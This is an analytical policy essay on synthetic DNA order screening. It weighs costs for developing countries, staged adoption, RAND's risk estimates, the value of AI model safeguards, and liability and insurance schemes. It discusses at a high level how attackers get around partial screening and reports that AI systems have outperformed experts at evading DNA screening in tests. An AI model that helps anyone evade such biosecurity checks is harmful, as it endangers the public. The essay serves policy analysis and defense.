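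Whether screening hampers researchers in developing countries depends on how suppliers do it. A check that clears a Ugandan malaria researcher in a day is easy to reconcile with Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, but one that refuses the same researcher for using a personal email address is not. Developing countries can therefore use the treaty to argue strongly for better-designed checks, but their case against having checks at all is much weaker.

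Supporters of screening also argue that poorer countries have the most to lose from a pandemic. The Institute for Progress guide notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage. This gives those countries a good reason to want screening, but it doesn't settle who should pay for it. A health ministry could accept the argument and still have more urgent uses for $50,000 than one supplier's compliance program, especially since screening paid for elsewhere would also protect its people.

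The open letter of June 2026 called screening one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures available, and free software supports that view. IBBIS's Common Mechanism is open-source and flags matches of 50 base pairs or more, according to the Center for Health Security. IBBIS developed it with experts from four continents and hosts it in Switzerland so that it doesn't appear to belong to any one country. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA's system, which is also free. Several servers together convert each piece of an order into a code and compare it with coded dangerous sequences, without seeing the order itself, so a supplier can screen orders without revealing its customers' designs. The supplier still has to pay for the costlier customer checks.

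In *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026), writing from SynBio4ALL Africa in Kampala, support a shared baseline of sequence screening, customer checks and records, and want suppliers to screen wherever the customer lives. But they warn that uniform rules may shut out poorer countries unless training, technical assistance and shared screening systems come with them. Zakaria and colleagues find that in many regions screening faces no opposition because governments haven't yet discussed it.

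### Staged adoption, shared systems and outside money

Zakaria and colleagues propose that suppliers adopt screening in stages. A company would first compare orders with a recognized list, confirm the customer's email address and affiliation, keep records, and name someone to handle suspicious orders. Stronger customer checks, outside testing and screening for AI-designed sequences would come later, and legal penalties would apply only after suppliers had a realistic way to comply. Kato and colleagues would instead match controls to four tiers, based on a setting's design capability, access to DNA, strength of oversight and clarity about liability. Neither scheme has been tried in practice.

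Starting small makes sense for a supplier that would otherwise do nothing, but a first-stage supplier would not qualify for the US list, so it would bear a cost without gaining a customer. A provisional listing that expired after two or three years could reward early effort, but would leave a known gap in the meantime. Kato and colleagues insist that a high-risk label under the tiers should bring assistance rather than exclusion, but a nervous supplier could use the label as a reason to refuse everyone in the country.

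Simple first steps also make sense because so many suppliers would have to start screening. To reach Sentinel Bio's 80 percent target, about 560 of 700 suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers. If only the 69 with identifiable screening do so now, another 491 would have to start by 2030.

Shared public systems could spare small suppliers from building their own. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* (2026) argues that safeguards need constant maintenance and that India's digital public infrastructure is an obvious candidate for the job. India has experience running such systems at scale. *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* (Rajkotwala and Jadhav, 2026) reports that the country's Aadhaar identity system has nearly 1.4 billion enrollments and that India has signed digital cooperation agreements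 with at least 24 other countries. In August 2026, India also offered open-source frameworks to the ten other BRICS members.

Digital identity would solve part of the researcher's problem. IBBIS guidance already lists DigiLocker, India's digital document service, among the ways to verify a customer who orders a sequence of concern. An Indian scientist with a personal email address could use it to prove who they are, but not that they have a legitimate reason to order a virus gene. Proving that would also require records of institutions and biosafety approvals, which somebody would have to collect and keep current.

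India's laws are the weaker part of the plan. The country has no national policy on DNA screening, so it would be exporting a tool for screening that it doesn't require at home. Rajkotwala and Jadhav add that no Indian statute defines digital public infrastructure or sets safeguards for it. Before connecting to such a system, a foreign supplier would want to know who could see its customers' orders. SecureDNA's method could keep the sequences private, but customer records would still need legal protection.

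International funding has so far gone partly to raising awareness. The US State Department paid for a series of online meetings with participants from Kenya, the Philippines, Indonesia and India, according to the Center for Health Security (2024), which ran them with the nonprofit CRDF Global. Each country's group designed a tabletop exercise to run later. Raising awareness is useful where governments have never considered screening, but it doesn't pay reviewers' salaries. Export credits for US screening companies would lower the price of their services abroad but do little to build expertise there.

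A fund that covered the fixed costs directly would be fairly cheap. Paying $50,000 a year to each of the roughly 630 suppliers without identifiable screening would cost about $32 million (€27 million), or 4 percent of the €660 million that RAND expects an EU mandate to cost each year. The fund would need less than that, because many of these suppliers are in rich countries or already screen. Richer countries would have a selfish reason to contribute, since an attacker can order from abroad.

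To help researchers, a regional verification office could confirm by telephone that a laboratory exists and that a scientist works there, and then share the answer with every supplier. If one employee cost $20,000 a year and verified 1,000 customers, each verification would cost $20. Foreign suppliers would probably rely on the office only if US and European regulators did too.

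## The risk that remains with the public

The buyer of a gene pays for it, and the supplier pays to check the order. If someone then uses the gene to start an epidemic, nearly all the victims will be people who had no part in the sale. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. The risk is a cost to the public even in years without an epidemic. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of losing €10 billion amounts to an average loss of €10 million a year.

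When a synthetic DNA supplier screens carefully, most of the benefit also goes to outsiders who pay it nothing, which the Institute for Progress guide describes as a positive externality. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so a supplier that considers only its own interests has little reason to spend much on prevention.

Laboratories and suppliers do bear a little of the residual risk as members of the biotechnology industry. RAND's estimate of harm includes the chance that a disaster would turn the public against biotechnology, which could reduce funding and discourage people from entering the field.

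### How much of the risk a mandate removes

RAND's model divides attackers into two groups. Naive attackers don't know that suppliers screen, so more screening directly lowers their chance of success. Strategic attackers understand the system's limits and try to get around it, but they have a limited number of safe attempts. They go ahead if any attempt succeeds, and otherwise give up or get caught.

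Partial screening achieves so little because attackers can try repeatedly. If an attacker tries three times and screening stops each attempt half the time, it stops all three only 12.5 percent of the time. That figure rises to 51 percent if screening stops each attempt 80 percent of the time, and to 73 percent if it stops each attempt 90 percent of the time. The Institute for Progress guide describes a separate model with a similar pattern, in which raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 percent changes almost nothing, but protection improves rapidly once the share passes 50 to 60 percent.

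RAND expects screening to prevent almost all accidents at laboratories without approval to handle dangerous pathogens, such as those caused by an amateur ordering something hazardous or a researcher ordering the wrong sequence. It expects no effect on accidents at approved laboratories, which could still obtain the same pathogens legally.

RAND attributes roughly half the risk to accidents and half to attacks, and about half the accident risk to approved laboratories. A mandate could therefore remove up to 25 percentage points of the total risk by preventing accidents elsewhere. Stopping 35 percent of attacks would remove another 17.5 points, bringing the reduction to about 42 percent. The table gives RAND's estimates of attacks stopped, with their ranges, and the share of total risk that each rule would remove. For the two weaker rules, the accident portion is the mandate's 25 points scaled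 down in proportion to RAND's estimates of accident benefits.

| | Guidance | Funding condition | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 1% (0–3%) | 6% (2–11%) | 35% (23–49%) |
| Total risk removed, at most | 2% | 11% | 42% |

The 42 percent is an upper limit because some suppliers and customers would not comply, and because it assumes that screening prevents every accident outside approved laboratories. Across RAND's range for attacks, the total would run from about 36 to 49 percent.

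These figures cover only EU measures. RAND does not assume that other countries adopt similar rules, and it expects most remaining attacks to succeed through suppliers outside the EU. It estimates that the benefits to the EU would rise by about half if an EU mandate led international suppliers to screen more carefully everywhere. Europeans face risk from orders placed outside the EU, in addition to the 58 percent or more of risk that a mandate would leave.

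The US policy of November 2026 is a funding condition, a type of rule that RAND expects to stop only 6 percent of attacks. The comparison is loose, because the US version is stricter than the one RAND modeled and the US market is larger. But private buyers can still use suppliers that don't screen, which is why a funding condition is so much weaker than a mandate in RAND's model.

RAND's estimates also allow a rough calculation of what the remaining risk would cost. Stopping 35 percent of attacks is worth an average of €2.3 billion a year, so the other 65 percent would cost about €4.3 billion. Preventing accidents is worth €1.8 billion a year, and at least that much accident risk would remain because approved laboratories account for half of the total. The EU public would therefore still bear at least €6.1 billion a year, about €14 per person, which is nine times the €660 million that RAND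 expects the mandate to cost.

The true amount may be much lower because RAND multiplied harm on the scale of COVID-19 by a probability that also covers much smaller epidemics. That probability, up to 1.5 percent a year, came from an expert survey that asked about a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. COVID-19 killed about 15 million, according to a World Health Organization figure cited by Righetti (2025) in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Righetti's own central estimate for an epidemic started by a lone attacker is 2.5 million deaths, a sixth as many.

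If harm fell in proportion to deaths, the remaining risk would cost the EU about €1 billion a year, and the mandate's benefits would only just cover its costs. Harm would probably fall by less, since even a smaller epidemic could close schools and businesses. RAND also leaves out benefits to people outside the EU. Even so, its estimated return of €6 for every €1 looks optimistic. The 42 percent figure does not depend on the size of the harm.

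### Accurate software and unscreened orders

Screening software works well on known threats. By July 2026, the median supplier in NIST's monthly tests was catching about 97 percent of the dangerous sequences. The tests are voluntary, so the suppliers that take them are probably better than average. Suppliers submit their answers through one of three partners, IBBIS, MITRE or SecureDNA, which pass anonymized results to NIST, so the public cannot see which companies failed. The tests cover only the software, and a supplier that correctly flags a sequence may still accept a poor explanation from the customer.

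Hovde and colleagues report that experts estimate 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. If dangerous orders were spread evenly across suppliers and the software at every supplier that screens matched the median in NIST's tests, screening would flag about 77 percent of them. The actual protection is lower because strategic attackers do not choose suppliers at random.

The 20 percent figure is uncertain. The suppliers' consortium has claimed since 2009 that its members hold about 80 percent of the gene synthesis market, but RAND points out that this remains unverified. The estimate of unscreened orders may simply be the remaining 20 percent of that market. If so, it is out of date and doesn't account for any companies outside the consortium that screen orders.

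According to the Institute for Progress guide, red-team studies, in which researchers test suppliers' defenses, have found that some companies that claim to screen orders do so inadequately. Some dangerous orders could therefore succeed even where screening is the norm. Several of the studies remain unpublished to avoid revealing specific weaknesses.

Uncertainty about which suppliers screen can protect the public. The guide compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in US cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. For the same reason, the guide warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The US policy depends on such a list. The list will save universities the work of investigating suppliers, but it may also increase the risk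 to the public.

### What dropping model safeguards would add

Dropping model safeguards would add little to the remaining risk if attackers' main problem is getting and handling materials. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argued early for concentrating on DNA orders, since nobody can turn a biological design into a physical agent without DNA. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, while hands-on laboratory work remains a substantial barrier.

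After seeing the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also predicted that the chance of an outbreak would only double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

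However, the novices' lack of laboratory skill does not show that they would have lacked materials, because the trial did not test whether a supplier would have stopped them from buying what they needed. Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis, standardized kits and widely available equipment have made materials less of an obstacle, while AI models are reducing the know-how required. If both trends continue, a materials-first policy would have to make materials harder to obtain again while the required know-how kept falling.

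Righetti estimated how much the risk could rise by multiplying the number of people who could make a dangerous virus by the chance that they would try, avoid being stopped, and start an epidemic. In one scenario, AI enables another 10 percent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. This raises the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths and about $100 billion in harm a year.

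A mandate that stopped 35 percent of these attacks would reduce the annual chance from 1 to 0.65 percent, still more than four times the original 0.15 percent. It would have to stop 85 percent of attacks to cancel the whole increase. The experts and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's work estimated a smaller rise, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, but cancelling that would still require stopping 83 percent. RAND's 35 percent applies to the EU alone, and mandates in all the main markets would stop more. They seem unlikely to reach 85 percent soon, though, because hundreds of suppliers have no known screening.

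In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4 percent with both model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening. If the two controls are equally effective and work independently, each alone would reduce the risk from 1.25 to about 0.7 percent. Dropping the safeguards and keeping only screening would then add roughly 0.3 percentage points to the annual risk, or at least 300 expected deaths a year.

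That calculation may overstate the benefit of safeguards, because the scenario also required the most capable models to stay proprietary. In practice, a restriction on one company's model works only until someone publishes an open-weight equivalent. Even a temporary restriction could still be worthwhile. By Righetti's figures, delaying the increase in risk by six months would avoid about 6,000 expected deaths, and it could give governments time to improve screening.

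The calculation may also understate the value of safeguards, because the two controls are not fully independent. Righetti's scenario includes AI help with getting around defenses such as DNA screening. The 2026 review reports that AI systems have already outperformed experts at this in some tests. Sentinel Bio warned in November 2026 that AI agents may leave many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. A model that refuses to help with evasion also protects the screening system, so someone who wants to rely on material controls has a particular reason to keep that safeguard, even if they would drop the rest.

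Most expert groups favor several layers of protection. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported that experts it convened agreed on the value of combining model safeguards with DNA screening but found it hard to measure how much AI increases anyone's biological abilities. That difficulty makes every estimate above less reliable. Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argued that a claim about added risk needs both a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust way to test it.

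Harvard's Belfer Center describes both layers as incomplete in the United States, where model safeguards are mostly voluntary and screening requirements do not cover the whole private market. If developers dropped their safeguards now, the public would bear the added risk immediately, while even the limited US policy on DNA purchases does not take full effect until October 2027.

### Who pays after a disaster

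COVID-19 cost the United States trillions of dollars in lost output, federal spending and long-term health effects, according to Hovde and colleagues. The costs of a human-caused pandemic would fall on much the same groups. Workers and businesses would lose income, hospitals would have to treat the sick, and taxpayers would fund the emergency response. The government could reimburse hospitals afterward, but most of the harm in RAND's model is illness and death, which fall on the victims and their families. No later payment can compensate the people who die.

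The attacker would be legally responsible but could never pay for more than a tiny part of the harm. Victims might sue the company that made the DNA, but they would first have to identify that company. The Institute for Progress guide notes that tracing misused DNA to its maker is difficult without good records. The US requirement to keep records for at least eight years should help, though only for suppliers the policy covers.

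Even a successful lawsuit would recover very little of the €12 trillion or more that RAND expects a pandemic like COVID-19 to cost the EU. Based on RAND's cost figures, Europeans would spend an average of about €1.7 billion a year on synthetic nucleic acids over the next decade. A year's revenue from every supplier in that market would cover less than 0.02 percent of the pandemic's cost.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate everyone it harms. Such a company also has less reason to be careful, because a supplier worth €10 million can lose only €10 million, whether its mistake causes €20 million of harm or €20 trillion.

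AI developers are much richer, but they face the same problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as an amount of damages that insurers could feasibly cover fully or mostly. At $1.15 to the euro, that is €17 billion, or at most 0.15 percent of RAND's estimate of pandemic harm. A developer could add its own assets, but victims and taxpayers would still bear nearly all of the losses.

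### Making AI developers or suppliers carry part of it

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes treating developers of the most advanced AI models like operators of nuclear power plants. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure against it. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and advise them on prevention.

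The proposal also makes the developer's liability exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else for the same event. After a biological attack, this could protect a DNA supplier that had ignored an obvious warning. A government that adopted the idea would need a separate penalty for careless suppliers.

Mandatory insurance could also conflict with a materials-first policy. An insurer that might face a large claim would probably charge more for a model without safeguards, or refuse to cover it. Developers might then keep their filters and vetting even though no law required them. Mandatory insurance would still differ from direct regulation, because the insurer would decide which safeguards were worth their cost. Publishers of open-weight models would be harder to include, because they may be in another country and cannot monitor downloaded copies.

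US nuclear insurance shows how much of a catastrophe's cost private companies could cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI catastrophes and suggests that the government demand security measures or premiums in return for its support. The paper reports that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit.

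That profit offers little reassurance about biological risks. In a pandemic that cost €12 trillion, the two private layers would pay about 0.1 percent. Investigators might also never establish which AI model or DNA supplier had helped an attacker, whereas a nuclear accident has an obvious source. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that many scholars favor no-fault compensation for AI harms where causes are hard to prove. A no-fault fund could pay victims sooner, but someone would still have to finance it. Few of those scholars want the state to pay the whole cost unless it is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

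Another approach is to charge companies for risk before a disaster happens. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil under which courts would award extra damages for smaller harms that signal a risk of catastrophe. The company would pay while it still had the money. The extra amount would be difficult to set because courts would have to estimate how closely the small harm was related to the large one.

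DNA suppliers could not pay in advance for all of the remaining risk. Under RAND's assumptions, it comes to €6.1 billion a year, more than three times the expected size of the EU market. If suppliers passed the charge on, DNA would cost more than four times as much. Even the lower estimate of €1 billion would raise prices by about 60 percent. Laboratories would bear most of the increase, and the lost research could easily outweigh the benefit.

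A 1 percent levy on sales would be affordable and would raise about €17 million a year, roughly what RAND expects EU governments to spend on enforcing a mandate. Laboratories would probably end up paying most of the levy too, and it would not reward careful suppliers, since every supplier would pay the same rate.

Fines for failing inspections would do more to encourage care. Inspectors could place mock orders and fine suppliers that filled them without adequate checks, which would apply Weil's idea without waiting for anyone to be harmed. The supplier that created the risk would bear most of the cost, because it would struggle to raise its prices while competitors that passed inspection could keep theirs down.
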